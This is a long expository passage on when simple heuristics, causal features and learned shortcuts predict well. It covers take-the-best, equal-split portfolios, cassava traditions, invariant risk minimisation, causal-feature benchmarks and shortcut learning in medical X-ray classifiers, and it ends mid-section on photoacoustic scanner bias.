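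The advantage of take-the-best is real but small, and it depends on the method it is compared with. The datasets had between 11 and 395 cases, so regression often had little data to work with. A Bayesian network, which estimates how the cues depend on each other and took days to compute, did better than take-the-best, though by no more than three points on average. Half of the datasets came from a regression textbook, so somebody had already chosen a short list of relevant cues. This also helped take-the-best, because choosing the cues is often the hardest part of the job.

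Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and other flexible methods at judging which of two German cities is larger. Take-the-best matched or beat the other methods when they were all trained on few cities, but did worse when they were trained on many. Brighton then noticed that the test had included the cities used for training, which favours methods that memorise. When he tested on new cities only, take-the-best was more accurate at every sample size. It seems to win because it ignores overlap between cues. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a variant that accounts for this overlap when ordering the cues, which reduced its accuracy on new cities to about that of the flexible methods.

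### Splitting money equally

Investors use an even simpler rule when they put 1/N of their money into each of N possible investments. The standard alternative, which Harry Markowitz published in 1952, is to estimate each investment's average return, how much its return varies, and how the returns move together, then calculate the mix with the best trade-off between return and risk.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared the equal split with 14 models of this kind on seven sets of market data. One measure of performance was the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a riskless investment divided by the standard deviation of returns. None of the models was consistently better than the equal split.

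An example from their earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), shows why the models struggled. Two investments both have an expected return of 8%, equal risk and a correlation of 0.99, so the best mix is half of each. But suppose the investor slightly overestimates the first return, at 9%. The formula then sets the weights in proportion to

9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91

which means investing 635% of her money in the first and betting 535% of it against the second. With realistic figures for the American stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the basic model would need about 3,000 months of data to beat the equal split with 25 investments, and more than 6,000 months with 50. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. The models do better with long records, few investments and a large true advantage for the best mix. DeMiguel and colleagues say explicitly that they are using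 the equal split as a benchmark and aren't recommending it.

Later researchers have qualified the result. Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, attribute much of it to the research design, which focused on portfolios with large estimation errors and extreme amounts of trading. They found that optimisation often beats the equal split, although trading costs can erase the gain. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. Again, no strategy beat the equal split on every dataset and measure, but more strategies beat it in at least some cases than in the original study. The basic model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 against 0.19 for the equal split on one dataset, and 0.06 against 0.22 on another.

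The newest results are also mixed. In *Semivariance and Semivolatility in Portfolio Selection* (2026), no model significantly beat the equal split on either of two groups of American stocks. In *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026), 11 of 15 portfolios built with the help of AI agents beat the equal split over six months, and 10 of 15 beat it over about two and a half years. These periods are short, and because the 15 portfolios were in the same market, they amount to far fewer than 15 independent tests.

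### When a rule fits its environment

Todd and Gigerenzer call a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it is adapted to the structure of its environment. On this view, whether a rule is good or bad depends on the environment in which it is used.

Take-the-best does well when the first cues matter much more than the later ones. If the weights of the cues are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each is larger than all the later ones together, so the later cues can never overturn an earlier one. Take-the-best then makes the same choices as a weighted sum. Four of the 20 datasets had this structure. Take-the-best also usually beats tallying when there are few cues relative to the number of things to compare. With many cues, tallying improves, because several good cues are more likely to outweigh a misleading one.

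Tallying does well against regression when there are ten cases or fewer per cue, when the cues correlate with each other, and when even the best weights would explain half of the variation or less. These conditions make weights hard to estimate or not worth estimating. Both rules also need the direction of each cue to stay the same. Todd and Gigerenzer think the most important cues are the most likely to stay useful when the environment changes somewhat. This is plausible, but random splits of a dataset could not test it.

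*The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) describes the equal split as "Never optimal, rarely costly". The rule is exactly optimal only under conditions that real markets will practically never meet. But near those conditions, the loss grows with the square of the distance from them, so an investor who is half as far away loses a quarter as much.

A critic can object that people often recognise the fit only afterwards. If a rule worked, it suited its environment, and if it failed, it didn't, and neither statement helps anyone who has to choose a rule today. Defenders reply that they state the conditions in terms that people can check beforehand, such as the number of cases per cue. Ceco, Shi and Wong (2026), in *Active Portfolio Management in Concentrated Equity Markets*, offer a good example. They compare the equal split with the whole market, where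 each company counts in proportion to its value. Roughly,

relative growth = change in diversity + ½ · accumulated dispersion

Diversity is high when market value is spread evenly over companies, and dispersion measures how much their share prices move relative to each other. Dispersion always helps the equal split, but a fall in diversity hurts it. The equal split therefore does badly when a few giants pull away from the rest, as in the dot-com bubble and the current AI boom. Ceco and colleagues used forecasts of diversity and dispersion to move money between the equal split and the market. On data from 1995 to 2024, this would have earned more than either, after trading costs.

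Feedback can also teach people which rule to use. In an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto, participants judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. Their choices moved towards take-the-best when that rule was right about 90% of the time, and away from it when a weighted sum was.

These replies answer part of the objection. Checking whether the first cue outweighs all the others takes data, and someone with enough data to be sure could probably fit a good model anyway. A rule can also be beaten even when the known conditions favor it. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment with steeply falling weights, in which take-the-best has no bias, and the variant that allows for overlap still beat it. Testing a rule on new cases is safer than arguing that it ought to fit. People can only learn from feedback that arrives soon enough for them to connect it with what they did.

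### Practices that nobody can explain

Cassava is a starchy root that feeds people in places where little else grows well. Bitter varieties release cyanide, and eating them without proper preparation can cause goitre, nerve damage or paralysed legs after some years. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reproduces cultural evolution researcher Joseph Henrich's account of how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon avoid these illnesses. They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, fibre and starch. They boil the liquid into a drink, and leave the fibre and starch to stand for two more days before baking them. The women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

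Boiling alone removes most of the bitterness and prevents stomach trouble. A mother who dropped the other steps would save hours of work and notice nothing wrong for years. Henrich calls such practices "causally opaque", because the people who follow them cannot easily work out what each step does. He thinks the practices developed over generations as people copied their healthier and more successful neighbours, and that those who follow them often do better to trust tradition than their own reasoning.

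Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans need much faith. The laborious early steps have benefits that anyone can notice. The last step takes time but hardly any effort, and Darna Dufour, who did most of the research on the subject, told Mercier and Morin that it gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that people like. Mercier and Morin concede that the Tukanoans may like the bread this way because they grew up with it.

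This is a good reply to the claim of blind imitation, but it leaves the cooks without the reason that matters for their health. If they wait for the taste, they are relying on a correlation between taste and safety, and a quicker way to make bread taste sour might break it. (A forum comment, *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures*, suggests that Tukanoans may also have evolved to cope with cyanide. That is possible, although Dufour's measurements show that the processing itself leaves very little.)

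Partial understanding is probably more common than no understanding at all. *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology* found that bow makers among the Hadza, one of the last foraging peoples, understand some of the mechanical trade-offs in their bows but not others.

Understanding why a practice works might sometimes spoil it. Naskapi hunters in Labrador used to heat the shoulder blade of a caribou and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Henrich suggests that this worked by making their choices random, so that caribou couldn't learn to avoid them. Hunters who understood this might have stopped trusting the cracks and gone back to their favourite spots. This explanation is attractive, but much less well established than the chemistry of cassava.

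### When survival counts as evidence

A practice's long survival is evidence of its usefulness only if a useless practice would probably have died out. Suppose that 90% of useful practices last for centuries. If only 10% of useless ones do, a practice's survival makes the odds that it is useful 9 times as high. If 80% of useless ones do, the odds become only about 1.1 times as high.

Useless practices disappear fastest when failure is quick, visible and harmful to the people who chose them, and when those people can see neighbours doing something else. People soon stop making a bow that breaks or eating a food that causes vomiting. Differences between places can provide further evidence that a practice works. Two biologists who examined 4,578 traditional recipes found that people in hotter countries, where meat spoils faster, use more of the spices that kill bacteria. This is better evidence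 that spices are useful than how long people have used them, though hot countries differ from cold ones in other ways.

Selection is weak when a practice is only a small burden, or when things usually turn out well without it. Bloodletting lasted for centuries partly because many patients recovered anyway. Selection is also weak against practices that do harm slowly, since people rarely connect an illness with what they began to eat ten years earlier. A practice's survival is therefore poor evidence that it is safe in the long run. The slowness of such harms is also a difficulty for Henrich's account of cassava processing, because copying healthy neighbours must have been a slow and noisy way to find the last steps. A practice can also survive because it helps a group grow or suits whoever is in charge, even if it is unpleasant or unjust for the people who follow it.

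Even good evidence from the past applies only while conditions stay similar. The doctor Hans Rosling, whom a reader quotes in reply to Mercier and Morin, investigated an outbreak of paralysis in 1981 in a region that lived on cassava. Everyone there knew that the roots needed three days of processing, and nobody had ever heard of a poisoning. Then the harvest failed and the government offered record prices for processed cassava. Poor farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate unprocessed roots straight from the field. A reformer who wants to drop an old practice should therefore find out what has changed since it developed, and try dropping it on a small scale long enough for any slow harm to appear.

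### The guard who is almost always right

Some rules have excellent records because they are never tested on a hard case. In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), the writer Scott Alexander imagines a security guard at a pillow shop who hears noises at night. The noise is always the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, and the owner could replace him with a rock that has "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it.

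Suppose a burglar comes on one night in 1,000, and a guard says "no burglar" every night. He is right on 999 nights in 1,000 but provides no information, because he is as likely to say it when there is a burglar as when there isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the chance of a burglar is 0.1% both before and after he speaks.

A guard who checks, by contrast, catches 8 of the 10 burglaries that occur over 10,000 nights and raises 500 false alarms. An undetected burglary costs $50,000, a timely alarm prevents the whole loss, and responding to any alarm costs $100.

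| | Always says no | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 95.0% |
| Burglaries caught | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| False alarms | 0 | 500 |
| Total cost | $500,000 | $150,800 |

The second guard is wrong about 50 times as often but saves the shop nearly $350,000. Accuracy weights false alarms and missed burglaries equally, although a missed burglary costs 500 times as much. When she raises an alarm, the chance of a burglar is only 8 in 508, or 1.6%, but that is well above the threshold for acting, L / (G + L), which is 0.2% here. Calling the police is therefore worthwhile after her alarm, though not on an ordinary night, when the risk is 0.1%.

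An employer who judges by track record will probably promote the wrong guard. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 nights pass without a burglary. If that happens, the first guard has a perfect record and the second has about 50 mistakes. Alexander tells a similar story about a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. The queen rewards the advisers who always say that it is safe, and after 500 years no other advisers are left. There is about a 61% chance that the volcano doesn't erupt in that time, so the story is fairly plausible.

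Consulting several experts makes this worse if they all privately use the same rule. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that all is well, then hears two experts reassure her. If she treats each reassurance as ten times more likely when all is well than when something is wrong, she will end up 99.999% sure. The reassurances told her nothing new, so she should have stayed at 99.9%, and her estimate of the risk is now 100 times too low.

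The always-no rule can still be the right one to follow. If no affordable check can tell a burglar from the wind, the owner should knowingly accept the risk and save the guard's wages, unless his presence deters burglars. To find out whether a guard adds anything, she can look separately at nights with and without burglaries, and work out what the missed burglaries and false alarms cost. One shop will have too few burglaries for this, but a company that guards 1,000 similar shops would see about 365 a year. It could also stage break-ins.

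## Judging whether the correlation will hold in a new setting

A company that has tested its guards at 1,000 pillow shops has to judge how much of that record applies when it takes on a jeweller. Most people who rely on an unexplained correlation face the same problem, because the next hospital, school or year always differs somewhat from the ones that supplied the data. Many researchers think the best general advice is to rely on causes.

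### The argument for relying on causes

The standard argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A causal relation reflects a mechanism, and the mechanism works the same way when conditions around it change.
2. A non-causal correlation depends on circumstances that vary from place to place, such as how many people in a town like pizza.
3. New settings differ from old ones mainly in these circumstances, and the mechanism behind the outcome stays intact.
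4. Therefore a predictor that uses only causal features (inputs that influence the outcome) should travel better than one that uses every correlation available.

The precise version of the first premise concerns all the direct causes of an outcome together. If S is the complete set of direct causes of Y, then for any two settings e and f

P(Yᵉ | Xᵉ_S) = P(Yᶠ | Xᶠ_S)

An equation that predicts Y from all its causes still holds when those causes become more or less common, as long as nothing interferes with Y directly and there is no hidden confounder. It can fail if some causes are left out. For example, if age and smoking both affect a disease, the risk at a given age will be higher in a town where more people smoke, even though neither effect has changed.

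### Searching for relations that stay the same

If causal relations are invariant, one can look for causes by looking for invariance. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure. It needs data from several settings, and in its simplest form it assumes

Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉγ + εᵉ

where only the direct causes have nonzero coefficients in γ, and μ, γ and the distribution of the noise εᵉ are the same in every setting. The procedure takes each possible subset of the inputs, fits a regression, and tests whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors agree across settings. It then reports only the inputs that appear in every subset that passed.

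If the test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the procedure reports a false cause at most 5% of the time. This is because the set of true causes passes with a probability of at least 95%, and whenever it passes, it contains every reported input, since the procedure reports only inputs that appear in every subset that passed. The procedure may still miss many true causes. With data from only one setting, it reports none, because even the empty subset passes. It also has to test about a million subsets for 20 inputs.

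Arjovsky and colleagues give an example that shows both the appeal of invariance and its price. Think of X₁ as exposure to a toxin, Y as the severity of an illness and X₂ as a symptom, all measured relative to their averages:

X₁ = noise with variance s

Y = X₁ + noise with variance s

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Suppose s is 10 in one town and 20 in another. The table gives the best coefficients for predicting Y in each town and the resulting average squared errors.

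| Inputs | Coefficients, s = 10 | Coefficients, s = 20 | Errors in the two towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| Symptom | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| Both | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the coefficient for exposure alone is the same in both towns, but predictions from exposure alone have errors ten to twenty times as large. If measurements of the symptom became noisier, the model that uses both inputs would still do better until the variance of that noise had grown 12-fold in the first town or 22-fold in the second. Arjovsky and colleagues nevertheless prefer exposure, because they judge a predictor f by its error R in the worst conceivable setting:

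R_OOD(f) = max R^e(f) over all settings e

Those settings include one in which somebody sets the symptom score to a million, and only a predictor that ignores the symptom survives that.

The procedure of Peters and colleagues also fails in this example, because the noise in Y differs between the towns. With about a hundred cases from each town, the test would tend to reject exposure, because the variance of its errors doubles between the towns, which is a large enough difference to detect. It would tend to accept the symptom, because its coefficients are too close to tell apart. The procedure would therefore probably report the symptom as a cause of the illness.

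That procedure also needs a list of meaningful variables, and a photograph of a cow is just a grid of pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for such cases. Let Φ be the part of a model that turns raw input into features, and w the final step that turns features into a prediction. IRM chooses both to

minimise Σ R^e(w∘Φ) over the training settings, subject to w being the best final step for Φ in every one of them

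Since this is very hard to compute, they replace it with a penalty. Φ now stands for the whole predictor, and training minimises

Σ [ R^e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R^e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Multiplying the predictions by w makes them more or less confident. With the cow pictures from two countries, a model that relies on grass should probably be more confident in the country where cows and grass are more strongly linked. The slope then can't be zero in both countries, so the model incurs a penalty. The number λ sets how much weight the penalty gets relative to accuracy.

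*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) explains that the main theorem behind IRM covers only linear models and requires training settings that differ enough from one another. A neural network trained with IRM has no such guarantee. Invariance by itself is also easy to achieve, since even a model that ignores its inputs can have it.

### When the unstable pattern is the better bet

Suppose one feature gives the right yes-or-no answer 75% of the time everywhere, and another is right 90% of the time in the training data but its accuracy varies elsewhere. If their errors are independent, a model trained on both will follow the unstable feature whenever they disagree, because odds of 9:1 outweigh odds of 3:1. The model is therefore only as accurate as the unstable feature.

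The stable feature is right 75% of the time, so the unstable feature can lose a good deal of its accuracy and remain the better choice, as long as it stays above 75%. In a new setting where the unstable feature is right 85% of the time, it is 10 points more accurate than the stable one, but where it is right only 10% of the time, it is 65 points less accurate and far worse than a coin toss.

If these are the only two possibilities, and the mild one has probability p, the unstable feature is better on average when

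85p + 10(1 − p) > 75

which means p > 65/75, or about 87%. (This is the rule q > L / (G + L) again, with G = 10 and L = 65.) Somebody who judges by the worst case will always choose the stable feature, and will give up 15 points of accuracy for as long as conditions stay as they were.

So even if all three premises are true, they protect only against large changes, and small ones could still occur. We need data to find out how large the changes are in practice.

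### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the conclusion on 16 tasks using tables of real records, from predicting income and voting to diagnosing diabetes and sepsis. The data for each task divided naturally into domains. To predict income, for example, they trained models on most regions of the United States and tested them on New England.

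They sorted the features using published research and help from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affected the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome affected it. A wider "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly affected the outcome, even if the outcome might also affect them. In some tasks they also identified anti-causal features, which are effects of the outcome. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 features were causal: education, sex, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure was anti-causal.

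They then trained about 42,000 models, using up to 23 methods on each set of features, and selected the best by accuracy in the training domain.

| Comparison | Result, within the margin of error |
|---|---|
| Accuracy inside and outside the training domain | All features did best in 16 of 16 tasks |
| Arguably causal features against causal ones | The wider set did at least as well in 16 of 16 |
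| Loss of accuracy in the new domain | Significantly smaller with all features than with causal ones in 7 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal features | Accuracy in the new domain improved in 5 of 5 |
| IRM and similar methods | Never better than ordinary models with arguably causal features, in 8 tasks |

The comparison with the strict causal sets is rather harsh. For two intensive care tasks, those sets had only 5 of 7,491 features, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the resulting models did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone. The wider sets are a fairer test, and models using them lost about as much accuracy in new domains as models using the full sets. This is stronger evidence against the standard argument, because if that argument were right, they should have lost less.

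Searching for causes automatically didn't help either. The procedure of Peters and colleagues found causes in only one of six tasks. Another well-known algorithm classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of being unemployed.

Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks. Only one task had subsets that beat the full set: predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly in an online learning tool. All the winning subsets left out the skill that the question tested, so the only feature worth dropping was one that surely affects whether a student answers correctly.

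### Explanations for the result

Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that none of this refutes the theorems, but they doubt that the theorems' assumptions hold in data of this kind. They also point out that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be universal. For instance, smaller classes seem to have improved teaching in Tennessee, but much less in California.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the causal features were often the unstable ones. They looked at Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains, for three tasks where causal features had done especially badly. The relation changed a lot for place of birth and race in the income task, and for age and some disabilities in the public health insurance task. It barely changed for many non-causal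 features. Machlanski and colleagues infer that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified some features or lacked data on important confounders.

A shift in one feature's relation to the outcome is not surprising, because the invariance in the first premise applies to the complete set of causes, and no survey records everything that affects a person's income. So the reply seems right about why the causal features failed, but it doesn't make choosing causal features good practical advice. Anyone who does so will usually have an incomplete set, which carries no guarantee of invariance. Machlanski and colleagues do support checking each relation for stability before relying on it, whether or not it is causal.

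Reddy and colleagues develop the idea that hidden confounders explain why a correlation changes between settings. If a confounder U is not recorded, P(Y | X) will generally change when U becomes more or less common, even if P(Y | X, U) is the same everywhere. A model can then learn a relation with the wrong sign. Suppose that in every school an extra hour of tutoring raises a pupil's test score by 5 points, but schools with weaker pupils offer more tutoring. Pupils at one school average 1 hour of tutoring and a score of 70, and pupils at another average 3 hours and a score of 60. If pupils at the same school get similar amounts of tutoring, a line fitted to the data from both schools will slope down by nearly 5 points per hour.

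In a simulation with this structure, Reddy and colleagues found that IRM and other methods designed for new settings made much the same mistake as ordinary regression. The regression recovered the correct direction when it was given summary statistics for each setting, such as the average of X. Adding a variable that carried information about U improved the predictions further. For the schools, the summary statistic could be the average hours of tutoring, and the added variable could be last year's test results.

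This would explain why non-causal features helped in Nastl and Hardt's tasks. When they removed such features one at a time, accuracy in the new domain fell without marital status when predicting income, without the patient's state of residence when predicting high blood pressure, and without the hospital when predicting sepsis. All three are plausible stand-ins for wealth, living conditions or severity of illness, which the data recorded poorly or not at all. A stand-in can also fail. Employer health insurance, for example, indicates a decent job only while employers keep offering it on similar terms.

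Nastl and Hardt raise the simpler possibility that the domains mostly contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. If people with the same features are equally likely to have the outcome whichever domain they are in, the best predictor in one domain is also the best in the others, and there is no reason to drop any feature.

### Using causes as a guide

Causal knowledge may be more useful for guiding a model than for restricting it. The program in *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) creates new features by combining columns of a table, for example by dividing one by another. It estimates which columns affect the outcome directly, indirectly or not at all. It then favours combinations that involve likely causes, but can use any column that improves its predictions.

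On American census data, they compared it with the original columns and with GRFG, a similar program without causal guidance. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

| Task and change | Original columns | GRFG | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
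| Employment, California to Texas | 0.81 → 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.39 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.37 | 0.79 → 0.72 |

In the new setting, building features without causal guidance gave worse results than using the original columns, while building them with guidance gave better results. In a separate test on familiar data, Malarkkan and colleagues grouped the columns at random, by correlation or by estimated cause. Grouping by estimated cause worked best, so the guidance seems to help.

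Three shifts is a small sample. CAFE also infers causes from records under strong assumptions, so some of the causes it identifies are probably wrong. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers made large changes to the causal effects themselves. In tests with hidden confounders, it was still slightly ahead of GRFG in one but behind it in another.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) also reports mixed results for models that predict how several interacting agents will behave. Adding a correct causal graph did not change the models' errors in new conditions when they learned from the same data and could observe the whole scene, but it did help when part of the scene was hidden or the layout changed.

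### What a fully robust agent must know

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind proved that any agent that copes well with a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, however it was trained. This seems at first to contradict Nastl and Hardt.

They measure how well an agent copes by its regret, the gap between its expected payoff and the best possible one. Suppose that for every change σ in a large class, the agent's policy π_σ satisfies

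E[payoff from π_σ] ≥ E[best possible payoff under σ] − δ

Then someone who sees only the agent's decisions can approximately reconstruct which variables affect which, and with what probabilities. The errors in those probabilities shrink to zero as δ approaches zero.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Imagine a woman who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not, in a region where planes sometimes seed the clouds. Tell her that the clouds have been seeded, but that with probability p something will keep the day dry regardless. If r is the chance of rain after seeding, the chance is now (1 − p)r. Suppose she stops taking the umbrella once p passes 0.375. Then

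(1 − 0.375) · r = 0.5

and r is 0.8. Now tell her that nobody has seeded the clouds, but that with probability p it will rain regardless. If she starts taking the umbrella at 0.375, the ordinary chance of rain r₀ satisfies

0.375 + (1 − 0.375) · r₀ = 0.5

and is 0.2. Her choices reveal that seeding raises the chance of rain from 20% to 80%, even if she has never put this into words.

The theorem needs several assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its reward, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Richens and Everitt expect that they can relax this assumption. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment. The agent must also do well under every mixture of "local" interventions, which change a variable without regard to the others. These interventions must cover all the relevant variables, including those the agent cannot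 observe. The proof also assumes that the agent is told which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that does well without being told must have learned at least as much as one that is told. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) addresses the harder task by having the agent track the probability of each possible change along with its beliefs about the current state.

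Nastl and Hardt's models fall far short of this standard, which requires almost perfect performance under all possible changes. Each model was tested under only one natural change. A model can do well in New England even if it would fail when people's occupations were reassigned at random.

Knowing the causes also differs from using only causes as inputs. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment with side effects. To judge these patients well, she has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect each other. But she will still look at the symptoms, which a model restricted to causal features would have to ignore because they are effects of the disease.

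The theorem gives a reason for pessimism about data from a single setting. If X and Y correlate, you usually can't tell from records of the two whether X affects Y or Y affects X. How to adapt to a change depends on that direction, so no training method can guarantee good performance under all such changes without experiments, outside knowledge or data from more settings.

### A procedure for a new setting

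Since neither "use only causes" nor "use everything" is safe as a general rule, the user has to think about the particular move. A sensible start is to list what could change, with help from people who know the new place, and then to ask which relations depend on each item. For a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients, part of the list might look like this:

| Possible change | Relation that depends on it | Test |
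|---|---|---|
| Asthmatics no longer go straight to intensive care | Asthma and survival | Compare hospitals with different admission rules |
| The hospital installs new record software | Recorded measurements and the patient's condition | Train on years before a change of software and test on years after |
| Patients are older | Perhaps only the mix of cases | Check the accuracy within each age group |

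The tests should use whole sites and whole years that were left out of training. Researchers often shuffle all their cases before dividing them into training and test sets, and Arjovsky and colleagues object that this destroys information about how the data vary from one source to another. Nastl and Hardt describe how other researchers trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. Accuracy dropped sharply when the hospital's record system changed in 2008, but held up much better when the researchers first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity. A shuffled test would have mixed records from before and after the change, and could have hidden the problem.

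The number of sites matters more than the number of patients. If a pattern holds at 10 out of 10 held-out sites, its failure rate at similar sites could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence. In the break-even example, the unstable feature was worth using if the chance of the disastrous setting was below about 13%. Showing that the chance is that low would take 21 sites without a failure. Few people have that many, so they also have to rely partly on the list of possible changes.

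Testing on held-out sites also covers only the differences among the sites in the data. If all of those hospitals send asthmatics to intensive care and the new one doesn't, even perfect predictions at those hospitals are no evidence that the model will be right about asthmatics at the new one. The user can then drop or correct the inputs that depend on this policy, accepting some loss of accuracy, or collect data at the new hospital before letting the model influence anyone's care.

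## Finding out which patterns a trained classifier uses

If a model's inputs are columns in a table, a hospital can drop the one that depends on its admission policy. A network that reads X-rays learns its features from pixels during training. Nobody has a list of those features, so the hospital has to test which patterns the network relies on.

### Why training produces shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes appeared in other places, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like.

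At least three rules fit the training pictures: judging by shape, judging by location, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on new pictures with the same layout, so a test on such pictures can't show which one the network has learned. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification. One training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. More pictures of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would fit all three rules too. (Animals also learn unintended rules. Geirhos and colleagues tell of rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls, until researchers found that they were smelling the paint.)

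The rule a network learns depends partly on the network's design and partly on which rule is easiest to learn. A convolutional network applies the same filters to every part of a picture, so it could not have used location in this way. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the effect of ease of learning with swans and bears. Colour alone separates nearly all of them but fails for polar bears. Shape would separate them almost perfectly, but it is much harder to compute from pixels.

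One experiment measured the preference for simple features using pictures with a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so a network could learn the two classes from either half. After a network was trained on 50,000 of these pictures, the halves were shuffled one at a time among the test pictures. Shuffling the digits reduced the network's performance to the level of guessing, while shuffling the photographs made essentially no difference, which showed that the network had used only the digits.

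Networks' preference for simple features can outweigh accuracy. In some of the artificial data, networks relied on the simplest feature even though it could be right only about 95% of the time and the complex features could be right every time. A plausible reason is that training adjusts a network in small steps that reduce its error, and once a simple feature has removed most of the error, the network has little left to gain from learning other features. Combining several networks didn't solve the problem. The networks also stayed confident when all the complex features contradicted the simple one, so a confident answer isn't evidence that a model has avoided a shortcut.

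These results come from data designed to contain one very easy feature. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier researchers used such data because they lacked a general definition of a feature. They give a definition and show the bias in networks with a single hidden layer, which are much simpler than those used to classify X-rays. Networks used in practice probably combine features more often than they rely on only one, but a milder preference for easy features is enough to cause problems, as medical imaging shows.

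### Images that reveal where they came from

In 2018, Zech and colleagues studied a pneumonia detector that did well on chest X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from other hospitals. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the network had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token that appeared on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the network could predict it reasonably well by identifying the hospital.

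Some invented numbers show how good. Suppose two hospitals supply 1,000 X-rays each, and 30% of the patients at the first and 2% at the second have pneumonia. A model that recognises only the hospital, and gives everyone at the first a higher risk, puts 300 of the 320 sick patients in the high-risk group and 980 of the 1,680 healthy ones in the low-risk group. Its AUC on the pooled data is

(300/320 + 980/1,680) / 2 ≈ 0.76

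Within either hospital, the model's AUC is 0.5 because it gives every patient there the same risk. A developer who tests only on pooled data would think the model had learned something about lungs.

In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported a similar failure in networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks seemed accurate but relied on features such as marks added to the image, and did badly at new hospitals. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later examined four COVID-19 datasets with networks that each recognise one suspicious property, such as sharpness. If a network that recognises only sharpness can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, a classifier could use sharpness as a shortcut. The paper found that both sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but found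 neither shortcut in the three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

Classifiers rely on shortcuts often enough to distort published accuracy figures. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* covers 13 clinical datasets with 207,487 patients, including X-rays, heart traces and discharge summaries. The usual tests overestimated accuracy at outside institutions by 20% on average. The researchers blame differences in how hospitals collect data. For example, a doctor who already suspects a certain lung disease may order a special scan, so the type of scan indicates what the doctor suspected.

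### Two machines of the same model

*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) tests whether images from machines of the same model can be safely pooled, as researchers often assume. A photoacoustic scanner fires laser pulses into the body and detects the ultrasound that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. This signal shows where blood is and how much oxygen it carries. The study used calf images of 295 people, taken with two scanners of the same model. Of these people, 153 had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs.

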